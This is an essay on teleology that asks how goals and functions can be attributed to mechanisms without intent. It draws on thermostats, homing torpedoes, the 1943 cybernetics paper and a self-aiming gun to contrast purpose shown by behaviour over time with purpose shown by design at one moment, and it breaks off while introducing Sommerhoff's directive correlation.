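# Attributing goals to systems without intent: the self-aiming gun, and purpose seen in behaviour over time or in design at one moment

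## What it means to say that a mechanism has a goal

People often describe things without minds as if they had goals. They say that a thermostat tries to keep the room at 20 degrees, that the heart is for pumping blood, and that an automatic anti-aircraft gun follows a plane across the sky. They don't suppose that the thermostat wants warmth or that the gun intends anything, but these descriptions are still informative. Someone who knows that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees can predict what the boiler will do when a window opens. A medical student who knows what the heart is for knows what to worry about when it weakens.

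All three statements are examples of teleology, the description or explanation of something by the end it serves or works towards. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal". In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a history of the concept, McDonough (2020) gives the central idea that some things happen, or exist, for the sake of other things. Hippos lie in mud to cool themselves, and lions' teeth are for tearing flesh. The first example is a behaviour, while the second is a body part, which keeps its role even when the lion is asleep. The three everyday statements differ in the same way.

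### Goals, functions and intent

The statements about the thermostat and the gun concern what a whole system does. The boiler comes on when the room cools, and the barrel follows the plane when it banks. Goal-directedness is a property of this kind of activity, which tends towards some outcome and adjusts when something disturbs it. The statement about the heart concerns the role of a part. A function is what a part or trait is for, and a part can have a function without adjusting to anything. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

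A device can have a goal while its parts have functions. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts the thermostat as arguably a goal-directed system and says the function of its bimetallic strip (two metals bonded together, which bend as the temperature changes) is to gauge temperature. On Tugby's own theory, a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it. Rival theories explain functions through natural selection or the part's present causal role, without reference to goals.

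On any theory, a function has to be more than an effect. The heart pumps blood and also makes throbbing sounds, and *Function and Teleology*, a handbook chapter, starts from the question of why only the pumping counts as its function. An effect can be useful without being a function. Doctors find the heart's sounds very useful, and noses hold up spectacles, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Most philosophers in this debate also want to allow for malfunction, so that a heart too weak to pump properly still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it.

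A behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Okasha discusses an example that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. Certain freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright took the goal of this movement to be a roughly constant level of light, which an experimenter can check with lamps, and its function to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong, since the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but he agrees that the goal and the function differ. The plankton respond to light, and the benefit varies along with it. An observer could therefore work out exactly what a system responds to and still not know how the response benefits it.

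A system has intent, beyond having a goal, when it represents an outcome to itself and acts in order to bring it about. McDonough's daughter has a thought about a cookie when she goes to the kitchen to get one, whereas the thermostat has no thought about 20 degrees.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything without intent really has a goal. Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that the core of the concept is wanting, and that we extend it to processes whose inner causes are suitably like a want. Ernest Nagel replied that a tadpole's development into a frog is a clear case of a goal-directed process, yet he saw no useful sense in which the genetic material behind it resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole but leaves open whether goal talk in biology is partly anthropomorphic.

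Machines raise a complication that the tadpole doesn't, because a person's intent is usually involved. McDonough describes a box that once held shoes and now holds his son's Lego. Both purposes came from people. The 20 on the thermostat's dial likewise comes from whoever set it. So the thermostat can have no intent of its own while a person's intent explains why it holds the room at 20 rather than 15.

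### Why goals seemed to need causes in the future

If the statement that a boiler came on at six so that the room would be at 20 degrees by seven is read as a causal explanation, the cause comes an hour after its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed this problem in 1988 as one of four reasons why teleology remained controversial in biology. (The others were that it was associated with a special life force, seemed to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attributed minds to things that have none.) Tugby thinks the worry rests on a misunderstanding and gives the example of a knife, which can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case, there is no future cut to influence the present. The same is true of goals. A dog may search for a ball that has sunk to the bottom of a pond. The dog never retrieves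 it, so the retrieval cannot be what causes the search.

The causes of a mechanism's goal-directed action are all in place before it acts. The boiler comes on because the room is now at 17 degrees and somebody earlier turned the dial to 20. The same is true of an anti-aircraft gun, even though it has to point at a place the plane has not yet reached. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked, without success, on a device for aiming such guns. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it was meant to extrapolate from tracking data to where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Such a forecast is computed from positions the plane has already occupied. If the pilot turns after the gun has fired, the shell still goes to the forecast position and misses.

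This removes the problem of backwards causation, but another problem remains. If a house's boiler is too small, a room may never get above 18 degrees all winter, yet people would still say that the thermostat is trying to reach 20. So whatever makes 20 the goal can't be the temperature the room actually reaches.

### Negative feedback

The mechanism most often discussed here is negative feedback, in which the measured gap between an actual state and a reference state drives a change that reduces the gap. It needs a sensor to measure the actual state, a comparator to find the difference between that measurement and the reference, and an actuator to reduce the difference. The actuator's action changes the next measurement, which closes the loop.

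A room might start at 17 degrees with the thermostat set to 20. The sensor registers 17, the comparator registers a shortfall of three degrees, and the actuator, here the boiler, comes on. When the room reaches 20, the boiler cuts out. If someone then opens a window, the cold air lowers the reading and the boiler comes on again, even though the thermostat has no information about the window. In older thermostats, a bimetallic strip is the sensor, because it bends with the temperature, and also the comparator, because the dial fixes how far it must bend before it closes an electrical contact.

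The word "negative" means only that the correction opposes the deviation. If an electrician wired the same parts backwards, so that the boiler came on when the room was too warm, each rise in temperature would bring more heat. That would be positive feedback, which adds to a disturbance instead of correcting it. A plain timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning has no feedback of either kind. It leaves the room comfortable on most winter days, but overheats it on a mild day because the room's temperature has no effect on the timer.

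A classic definition comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth with Wiener and Bigelow. It describes an object under negative feedback as "controlled by the margin of error" at which it stands relative to a fairly specific goal. Because this definition already uses the word "goal", anyone who hopes to explain goals through feedback has to replace the word with something like "reference state", and then say what makes one state the reference.

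### Behaviour over time and form at one moment

Diachronic teleology is purpose attributed to a system because of how it behaves over time. Suppose a dog runs after a thrown ball. When the ball glances off a tree, the dog changes direction. It goes round a bench in its way, picks up the ball and brings it back. Anyone who has watched all this has good grounds for saying that the dog's goal was to fetch the ball. A photograph of the dog in mid-stride would not provide those grounds, since a dog fleeing a wasp might look much the same.

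Synchronic teleology is purpose attributed to something because of the form of its design at one moment. For example, a corkscrew may never have opened a bottle and perhaps never will, but somebody who picks it up can tell what it is for without seeing it do anything. It has a sharp point, a spiral about as long as a cork, and a crosswise handle that a hand can turn and then pull.

"Diachronic" here refers to the time the behaviour takes, which is a minute or so for the dog. Neither "diachronic" nor "synchronic" refers to the history that produced the thing, so these judgements don't depend on how retrievers were bred or how the corkscrew was made.

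Behaviour is informative about a goal mainly when something gets in the way. An observer learns much less from a dog that runs straight across an empty lawn to a ball at rest than from one that has to go round a bench to reach it. Form is informative only to someone who knows the circumstances it fits, so a person from a place without corked bottles might well take a corkscrew for a small drill. Sometimes only form is available, as when palaeontologists study an extinct animal from its fossilized remains. Both kinds of evidence are available for the self-aiming gun that Thompson (2018) discusses in *Formalizing the concept of design*.

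### What makes the attribution true

When we attribute a purpose to something, we need to distinguish the evidence for the claim from what makes it true, and able people have failed to do this. Similarly, a rash is evidence that a child has measles, but the child has measles because of a virus. A doctor who confused the two would think that covering the spots cured the disease.

Okasha reconstructs a dispute between Mayr and Nagel over what makes a process goal-directed. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program guides it, and by a program he chiefly meant instructions written in DNA. Nagel objected that people judge a process to be goal-directed by watching it, without observing any program, so their judgement must rest on something else. Okasha finds this unconvincing because it confuses how we can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. Mayr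 could accept everything Nagel claims about how people judge and still be right about what goal-directedness is. Okasha has separate doubts of his own about genetic programs.

Tugby's first requirement for a theory of function is that it specify what in the world makes true function claims true. For purposes in general, two of the three main candidates are history and present structure. On the historical view, hearts are for pumping because pumping kept earlier hearts, and the animals that had them, in existence. On the structural view, a thermostat has its goal because of how its parts are now connected, regardless of who connected them or why. Aristotle anticipated the structural view in one respect, since he placed the ends of living things in their own natures rather than in the plans of a divine craftsman.

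The remaining candidate is an observer's interpretation. Okasha describes a family of views on which human beings project goals onto the living world. Some proponents want to remove talk of goals from science, while others would keep it as useful but not literally true. Kant held that we must reason as if nature had purposes, although we can never establish that it does. In the twentieth century, Daniel Dennett made the usefulness of such descriptions central to his intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

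The two kinds of evidence and the three candidates for what makes an attribution true give a grid with six places.

| Evidence | True because of history | True because of present structure | True under an observer's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour over time** | "The swallow is flying south to reach warmth." We watch the flight; selection among its ancestors makes the statement true. | "The thermostat is keeping the room at 20." We watch the temperature after a window opens; the wiring makes the statement true. | "The gun is following the plane." We watch the barrel; the statement holds as a way of predicting where the barrel will point next. |
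| **Form at one moment** | "The corkscrew is for opening bottles." We see the spiral and the handle; the maker's purpose makes the statement true. | "The valve is for stopping backflow." We see a flap that opens one way; its present part in the circulation makes the statement true. | "That flat stone is a seat." We see its height and shape; a walker's way of regarding it makes the statement true. |

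The way an observer came to attribute the goal determines the row. The column is open to argument, and the placements in the table are only illustrations. Someone who thinks that all purpose in artefacts comes from their makers would move the thermostat and the gun to the left, while someone who thinks that all talk of goals is projection would move everything to the right. Further observation will not settle the disagreement, because a year of temperature readings from the same room is compatible with all three columns.

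Even if having a goal is defined as behaving in a certain way, so that the evidence for a goal is also what makes the claim true, whether a mechanism has a goal still depends on its present structure. Nagel's objection to Mayr pushed him towards a definition of this kind. A thermostat in a sealed, undisturbed room has the goal of 20 degrees as much as any other thermostat does, if thermostats have goals at all, but the only behaviour to observe is a steady temperature. This room differs from one that just happens to stay at 20 because of what the thermostat would do if a window opened, and that depends on how the thermostat's parts are connected now. Defenders of the behavioural view therefore still have to say which structures count. Rosenblueth and colleagues' candidate was negative feedback.

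## The homing torpedo and the ordinary gun: purpose defined by feedback

A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism turns when its target turns. An ordinary gun works the same way whatever its shell hits. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that the torpedo therefore has a purpose of its own and the gun has none, even when somebody uses the gun purposefully. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", according to Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*.

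### The problem of aiming at aircraft

The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns, as *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts. The device had to forecast a position well ahead of the plane, because a bomber flying at 360 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in the 20 seconds a shell might need to climb to its height.

Rosenblueth had been the chief collaborator of the physiologist Walter Cannon, who used the word "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps quantities such as its temperature steady. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, adds that the information going round such closed loops mattered, not the energy, in both organisms and machines.

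### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object only through its inputs and outputs. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. They leave the object's internal structure to a separate "functional" kind of study. (This use of "functional" is unrelated to function in the sense of what a heart is for.) They define behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that someone could detect from outside. This definition covers almost everything, so they divide behaviour into kinds.

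"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from the input or stays outside the object. A thrown stone is passive because the throw supplies its energy, and a soaring bird is passive because it only uses energy in the air. A clock counts as active because its spring stores energy from the last winding, and a gun counts as active because the charge, not the trigger finger, drives the bullet.

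In this scheme, active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, such as the torpedo's striking the ship. The clock's behaviour is not purposeful by this definition because its hands, though they move in an orderly way, are not moving towards a final position. The only other category is "purposeless (or random)", so the clock is classed with a roulette wheel despite its regularity.

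Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A frog striking at a fly has no such feedback, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The torpedo and the cat have it throughout the chase. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback, a much narrower meaning than usual. They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to imply that the frog's strike has no purpose. The two claims are probably compatible, because they require signals from the goal only "at some time", and the frog sees the fly before it strikes.

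The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well. The anti-aircraft problem has the same form, with a shell in place of the stone. An animal's senses also limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because a smell gives it information about space but not about time.

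| Case | Supplies its own energy | Has a goal | Signals from the goal during the action | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown stone | No | | | |
| Clock | Yes | No | | |
| Ordinary gun | Yes | No | | |
| Frog striking at a fly | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Amoeba following a source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, first order |

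The torpedo's last entry is open because a torpedo could steer toward the ship's present position or a future one. Rosenblueth and colleagues say only that servomechanisms (their word for intrinsically purposeful machines) exist of both kinds. They admit that each division singles out one feature arbitrarily and that other schemes would also work. They chose this one partly because it highlighted the importance of purpose and applied to both animals and machines.

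### Why the torpedo has a goal and the gun doesn't

Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A gun may serve a definite purpose, they say, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to its performance, since anyone can fire it at random. If a shell falls short, the gunner sees the splash and raises the barrel. This is a feedback loop, but it relies on the gunner to detect the error and respond. A homing torpedo does both itself. When the target ship turns, the signals reaching the torpedo change and its rudder moves, even if the crew that fired it doesn't know about the turn. By the same reasoning, a gun that tracked an aircraft and aimed itself would belong with the torpedo.

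"Intrinsic" often has a different meaning in this debate. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, defends a tradition in which a purpose is extrinsic if a maker or user bestows it, and intrinsic if it arises from the thing's own activity, as a living body's growth and self-repair do. In this sense, all artefacts, including torpedoes, have only extrinsic purposes. Nahas thinks that the 1943 paper blurred this distinction. Both sides can be partly right, since the torpedo does its own correcting, but towards something that a navy chose. The classification does not address whether a goal needs to originate in the system that pursues it.

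One of the paper's own examples makes it harder to separate the gun from the torpedo. To illustrate purposeful behaviour without feedback, Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a machine set to strike a luminous object although it can't detect light. It's hard to see how this differs from a gun aimed at a lamp, since a person did the aiming in both cases. If the gun has no goal of its own, the machine shouldn't have one either, and the frog has a better claim to one than either because it used its own eyes. The distinction works well only for machines with feedback.

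The definition of purpose also depends on what an observer "may" interpret as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that this is vague, but defend the concept by appealing to voluntary action. They argue that a person who decides to drink selects a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions, so the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. They add that an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain triggers a movement but not a purpose. This defence is odd because their method leaves out what goes on inside, and a voluntary movement could look the same from outside as one produced by an electrode.

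### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950, and the October issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply and his rejoinder one after another. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he objected to almost everything in their paper. His targets included their criteria for purpose, their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

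These complaints concern whether the definition admits too much. Suppose a firework rocket burns out and lands on a greenhouse. It supplied its own energy and finished in a definite spatial relation to another object. A clock, too, eventually runs down and stops with its hands at a definite angle. Taylor thought C. A. Mace had argued cogently in 1935 that any actual result of such a process could plausibly be called its goal. Requiring feedback excludes both examples, because the rocket would not have changed course if the greenhouse had stood elsewhere, and nothing in the clock corrects it towards the position where it stops. Taylor's objection is therefore stronger against the broad category of purposeful behaviour than against the narrower category with feedback.

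According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation (1990)*, he also held that talk of purpose was superfluous because ordinary causes, of the kind physicists cite, could explain everything the torpedo did. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already granted most of this in 1943, when they wrote that systems with and without feedback are equally deterministic. They were classifying behaviour and did not claim to have found a new kind of cause. A wiring diagram does explain each movement of the rudder, but someone can predict from the goal alone what the torpedo will do if the ship turns to port.

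Taylor raised a harder objection, suggesting that it is difficult for an observer to pick out the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Perhaps people say that the torpedo's goal is the ship only because they know what navies want. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) cites a counterexample from Rosenblueth and Wiener. Somebody might design a weapon that, contrary to the designer's intentions, is organized in a way that leads it to kill innocent people. The weapon's goal would then differ from the designer's intention, so the goal can't just be a copy of the intention.

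This example counts against the view that the designer determines a weapon's purpose. It doesn't fully answer Taylor, because the observer still has to decide how to describe what the weapon is doing. "Killing innocent people", "killing whoever is nearest" and "flying towards warmth" may all fit what it has done so far.

In his rejoinder, Taylor agreed that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted the criticism that he had offered no account of his own, and supplied one based on desire and belief. Roughly, an agent acts purposefully when it wants something and believes that its action will bring it about. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also remarked that people don't have to observe their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do. This makes it less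 plausible that the purpose consists in the pattern others see, though it doesn't refute a behavioural definition, since a person might have private evidence for a fact that others learn by watching.

He also pointed out that the mechanical view of purpose was not new. In 1917, Perry had examined a nearly identical thesis in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry himself provisionally defined a purposive action as one that occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects.

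### When the target has gone

Suppose the ship has sunk and the torpedo keeps circling. Under the 1943 definition, it is hard to say that the torpedo is searching for a target, though most people would say so. The definition treats a goal as a relation to another object, and feedback requires signals from the goal. Here there is no object and there are no signals, so there is no margin of error to control the torpedo's behaviour.

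Israel Scheffler, in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and again in a 1963 book, raised this difficulty for behavioural accounts in general. As Tugby explains, Scheffler thought that such accounts let an observer attribute a goal only from similar behaviour in the past. The observer sees a type of system reach an outcome by several routes and despite several disturbances, then attributes that goal to the next system of the same type. Lowell Nissen later called these "trial and success" theories and objected that they ignore behaviour whose goal is never reached. An observer could handle the case of one sunken ship by relying on earlier torpedoes that hit their targets, but would have no successes to rely on if that type of torpedo had always missed.

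Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves describe a failure of this kind, in a machine that steers towards a moving light but corrects too strongly. In a simplified version, each correction turns the machine through *k* times the angle by which it is off course, leaving an error of (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the same 10 degrees becomes 15 degrees on the other side, then 22.5 degrees on the first side, and the machine swings ever more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. As the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further until the water spills.

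The patient plainly had the purpose of drinking, but it is less clear what gives the machine its purpose. Its feedback now adds to the error, so strictly it no longer meets the definition of teleological behaviour. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues still call the light its goal, and they identify this goal by supposing that someone designed the machine "with the purpose of impinging upon a moving luminous goal". This is the tacit appeal to human purposes that Taylor suspected.

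### Too many goals

Dropping the requirement that a system reach its goal leads to what Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals: the system's behaviour doesn't determine which outcome is its goal. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its posture is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird.

Even a torpedo that hits its ship has too many possible goals, because it has also reached every point on its path. The word "final" in the 1943 definition excludes those points, but it still allows the patch of seabed where the wreckage comes to rest. A better way to exclude them is to repeat the trial. If the torpedo starts from another position, or the ship turns, the torpedo will reach the ship by a new route that misses the old points. Philosophers call this plasticity, which means reaching the same outcome from different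 starting points or by different routes. A related property, persistence, means returning to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity and persistence single out the ship, since the path and the wreckage's resting place differ each time.

When two outcomes always occur together, more trials can't show which one is the goal. Suppose the torpedo steers by the sound of propellers. Whenever it reaches an ordinary ship, it also reaches the loudest noise in the area. The ship's crew could separate the two by towing a noisemaker some distance behind them, and the torpedo would then head for the noisemaker. An observer who goes by behaviour alone will conclude that its goal was the noise all along and that it has succeeded. The sailors who fired it will say that its goal was the ship and that the decoy has fooled it. Both descriptions fit every movement the torpedo made. The observer may have good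 behavioural reasons to prefer the noise, but on that view no decoy could ever fool a torpedo.

### Putting the goal inside the system

Andrew Woodfield saw an obvious remedy for the missing target: define a goal by what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had come out of the hole, the cat would have pursued it. If a ship had come within range, the circling torpedo would have turned towards it. This explains why the torpedo counts as searching even with no ship in range. It helps less with surplus goals, since the cat would presumably have pounced on a small bird as well.

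Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions of this kind either meet counterexamples or become empty. For example, a torpedo might be built so that the first loud noise to reach its hydrophones, or underwater microphones, burns out the steering circuit. As the torpedo circles in a quiet sea, its circuit works and it seems to be searching for a ship, but it would not pursue one, because the ship's noise would destroy the circuit. A defender of the definition could reply that the torpedo would pursue a ship unless something prevented it from pursuing its goal, but then the definition uses the word "goal", which it was supposed to explain. Tugby compares these problems to the failure of attempts to define a disposition such as fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object. He suggests that being goal-directed may be a real property of a system, perhaps a kind of power, that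 no list of behaviours can replace.

Woodfield distinguished externalist theories, which identify goal-directed behaviour by its outward form, from internalist theories, which also require processes inside the system. His own theory was internalist, and the processes it required were wants, or causes suitably like them. Appealing to wants addresses both of Scheffler's difficulties, because a child can want to see a unicorn although there are none, and a cat beside an empty hole can want a mouse and not a bird.

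How well this works for a torpedo depends on its mechanism. Suppose it has a hydrophone on each side and a circuit that turns the rudder towards the louder side until the two signals match. The circuit's reference state is then equal loudness. This reference stays fixed in the wiring when the sea is empty, so the missing target is no longer a problem, and nothing in the circuit corresponds to the points along the path. But if the torpedo's goal is the state its circuit represents, that goal was always equal loudness rather than hitting a ship, and the sailors were wrong to say that the noisemaker fooled it.

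An internalist who wants to agree with the sailors has to explain why a voltage in the torpedo represents a ship and not a noise. The obvious answer is that the designers intended it to, but this brings human purposes back in. Alternatively, the internalist can accept that the torpedo's only goal is to balance two signals, or that it has no goal because its inner states are too unlike wants. Denying that it has a goal fits ordinary doubts about whether torpedoes really try to do things, but it means rejecting the example of purpose that Rosenblueth and colleagues thought clearest.

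A purely behavioural definition can't easily adopt Woodfield's solution. Simon (1976) observed in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* that most of the philosophers who took up the problem hoped to replace words such as "goal" with non-teleological ones. Explaining goals through wants doesn't do that unless someone can first explain wants, because a want is already directed at something.

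Making goals depend on an inner state also undermines the common treatment of animals and machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues could put a cat and a torpedo in one category because they looked only at behaviour. They knew that the two were very different inside, the cat working with proteins and ions and the torpedo with metal and electrons. Those differences in material may not matter, since a metal circuit can hold a reference state too. But if having a goal depends on an inner state, watching the cat and the torpedo chase things is not enough to establish that both have goals. Two torpedoes might even pass all the same tests while only one had the right kind of inner state. A strict behaviourist would deny that this could make any difference to their purposes. Rosenblueth and colleagues could not easily deny it, since they had said that an electrode in the motor cortex can produce a movement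 without producing a purpose.

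## The self-aiming gun: purpose in behaviour over time and in design at one moment

An observer who can't open a machine can still change what happens around it and record how it responds. Nicholas Thompson, an ethologist (someone who studies animal behaviour) and emeritus professor at Clark University, used a gun to illustrate what design looks like from outside. The source is an informal October 2018 thread, "Formalizing the concept of design", on the mailing list of FRIAM, the Friday Morning Applied Complexity Coffee Group.

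During the Second World War, a machine called the M9 director aimed anti-aircraft guns. It was especially effective against German V-1s, an early form of cruise missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *Hitting a Moving Target*, its designer, Bell Labs engineer David Parkinson, conceived it in a dream.

### Levels of design

A self-aiming gun has to use information about a target's path to decide where to fire. Thompson describes a function that connects an array of trajectories with an array of firings. For example, suppose a ship bears 40 degrees from the gun and moves 4 degrees to the right between one measurement and the next. If a shell takes three of these intervals to arrive, the barrel should point at 40 + 3 × 4 = 52 degrees. If the ship is moving left at the same speed, the barrel should point at 28 degrees.

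An anti-aircraft gun needs a different function because an aircraft, unlike a ship, can climb and dive. On Thompson's account, a gun that dealt with both would have two levels of design. The lower level relates trajectory to firing, and the higher level matches that function to the type of target.

To detect the higher level, an observer has to change the type of target while keeping the trajectory the same. Suppose a speedboat crosses the harbour, and then an aircraft flies just above the water along the same line at the same speed. A gun with only the lower level would respond identically to both. If the gun raises its barrel a little for the aircraft alone, to allow for a climb that hasn't started yet, then the type of target affects its aim.

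Thompson thought layers of design would help ethologists describe what animals do. A bird might dive into a hedge to escape a hawk but fly up to escape a cat. Whether it dives or flies up depends on the kind of predator, and its exact path depends on how the predator approaches.

Another member of the list, who signs as Glen, objected that this assumes a strict hierarchy (quoted in full in Charles, 2018). Glen imagines a gun that selects its tracking routine by the target's type (ballistic, air or water) and also by its speed. Speed is part of the trajectory, so it belongs to the lower level, but this gun also uses it to make the higher-level choice of routine. Such a gun might well use the same routine for air and water targets. Glen accepted that most artificial systems follow a strict hierarchy but suspected that living things don't. Thompson had called sex the only essentially social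 motive, and Glen replied that even going to the water hole is partly social in animals that follow one another there.

The objection works against strict layers but is weaker against Thompson's broader idea, because Glen's gun still has one function that selects among others. However, anyone can also redescribe a two-level gun as having one level. One rule could take the target's type and path together and give the shot, replacing the rule that picks a routine by type and the routine that turns a path into a shot. Both descriptions predict the same shots, so we could not choose between them from records of normal firing, though a fault might help us do so. If the part that identifies targets broke, a gun with separate routines might treat every ship as an aircraft, whereas in a gun with a single large table, a fault in one entry would spoil only one kind of shot. "Two levels" may therefore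 be a convenient description of the gun's behaviour or a claim about its mechanism, and the claim about mechanism needs more evidence.

Charles connected the gun to the work of the psychologist E. B. Holt. For Holt, saying that someone is trying to leave a room describes how the person is acting. The description covers both the movements that take place and other actions that would have led to other outcomes. If the door is locked, a person who is trying to leave will probably try a window or call for help, while a person who was only pacing will turn round.

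### Following a ship step by step

The same approach works for a gun. Suppose the shell's flight time can be ignored, so the gun only has to keep its barrel pointing at a ship. At each step it measures its bearing error, the angle between the barrel and the ship, and turns the barrel through half that angle. If the barrel starts at 0 degrees and the ship is stationary at 40, the barrel moves to 20, then to 30, 35 and 37.5. If it starts at 80, it moves to 60, 50, 45 and 42.5. If a sailor knocks the barrel further off target, the gun makes a larger correction at the next step. This negative feedback gives the gun both plasticity and persistence.

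If the ship keeps moving, the gun never quite catches up. Suppose the ship moves 4 degrees a step. At each step the gun removes half of the old error, but the ship's movement adds 4 degrees, so an error of *e* becomes *e*/2 + 4. The error settles at 8 degrees, because the barrel then turns 4 degrees a step, as far as the ship moves. An engineer can remove this lag by adding the ship's velocity to each correction. The barrel then turns through half the error plus 4 degrees, and the error halves at every step as if the ship were standing still.

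| Step | Ship | Barrel, correcting half the error | Lag | Barrel, also adding the ship's velocity | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 48 | 32 | 16 | 38 | 10 |
| 3 | 52 | 40 | 12 | 47 | 5 |
| 4 | 56 | 46 | 10 | 53.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 58.75 | 1.25 |

A photograph of the simpler gun, taken once the lag had settled, would show the barrel pointing at open water 8 degrees behind a ship. Nobody could tell from the barrel's direction that the gun was following anything. Someone with the whole record could see that it was following the ship, and could also work out what fraction of its error it corrects. If that fraction is fixed, the lag equals the ship's speed divided by the fraction, so a lag of 8 at a speed of 4 means the fraction is a half.

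Even perfect tracking can mislead. Suppose a ferry crosses the harbour every day at noon, moving 4 degrees a step, and a clock turns a barrel at the same rate from the same starting point. The barrel stays on the ferry all the way across. One day the ferry's engine fails in mid-harbour, and the barrel keeps turning to the far shore. A gun with feedback would have stopped, perhaps after overshooting. If it also allowed for the ferry's velocity, calculated from the last two bearings, it would overshoot by 4 degrees, then reduce the gap to 2 degrees and then to 1.

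### Eight guns that never move

In a different imaginary harbour, eight narrow channels fan out from an island fort. Ships can't leave the channels because the water elsewhere is too shallow. The fort has eight guns on fixed mounts, one pointing straight down each channel. Anyone who knows about the shallows can see from a single aerial photograph how well the guns fit the terrain.

The fit is very unlikely to be an accident. If each barrel could point into any of 36 sectors of ten degrees, and someone set all eight at random, the chance that they would cover the eight channels with one gun each is 8!/36⁸, or about one in 70 million. But a close match doesn't establish a purpose. Eight boulders at the foot of eight gullies match the gullies just as closely, because each boulder rolled down one. Purpose is plausible at the fort because the match means that a shell from each gun will travel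 along the only path a ship can take.

The photograph doesn't show what would happen if the terrain changed. If dredgers moved one channel 20 degrees to the east, the gun that covered it would keep pointing at the old channel, while a self-aiming gun would follow the ships to the new one.

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy drew a similar contrast in *General System Theory* (1968), between static and dynamic teleology. Static teleology, or fitness, is an arrangement that seems useful for some purpose, such as the fixed guns. Dynamic teleology is the directedness of a process. The Union of International Associations' online encyclopedia lists four forms of it.

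In the first form, a process heads towards a final state and can be described as if its present behaviour depended on that state. The self-aiming gun fits, since its bearing after *n* steps is 40 − 40/2ⁿ, a formula that includes the final bearing of 40 degrees. But a cup of tea cooling to room temperature follows the same kind of formula. The second form is directedness based on structure, which the gun has because of how its parts are connected. The third, equifinality, is much the same as plasticity, which the barrel shows by reaching 40 degrees whether it starts at 0 or 80. The last is true purposiveness, in which foresight of the goal determines the behaviour. The gun lacks this even when it forecasts where the ship will be, because the forecast is only about the ship's position and not about hitting it.

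Von Bertalanffy's static and dynamic teleology are close to synchronic and diachronic teleology, but his terms classify the things observed, while the other pair classifies the observer's evidence. An engineer who examined a self-aiming gun in a warehouse could find the sensor, comparator and motor and conclude that the gun would follow a ship. That would be synchronic evidence of dynamic teleology. A visitor who had never seen the channels on a map might work out what the fixed guns were for by watching them hit ships for a month, which would be diachronic evidence of static teleology.

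### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff defined "directive correlation", which lets us compare the two harbours more exactly. Roughly, it means that a system has a matching response for each of a range of possible circumstances, and each circumstance paired with its response leads to the same outcome.

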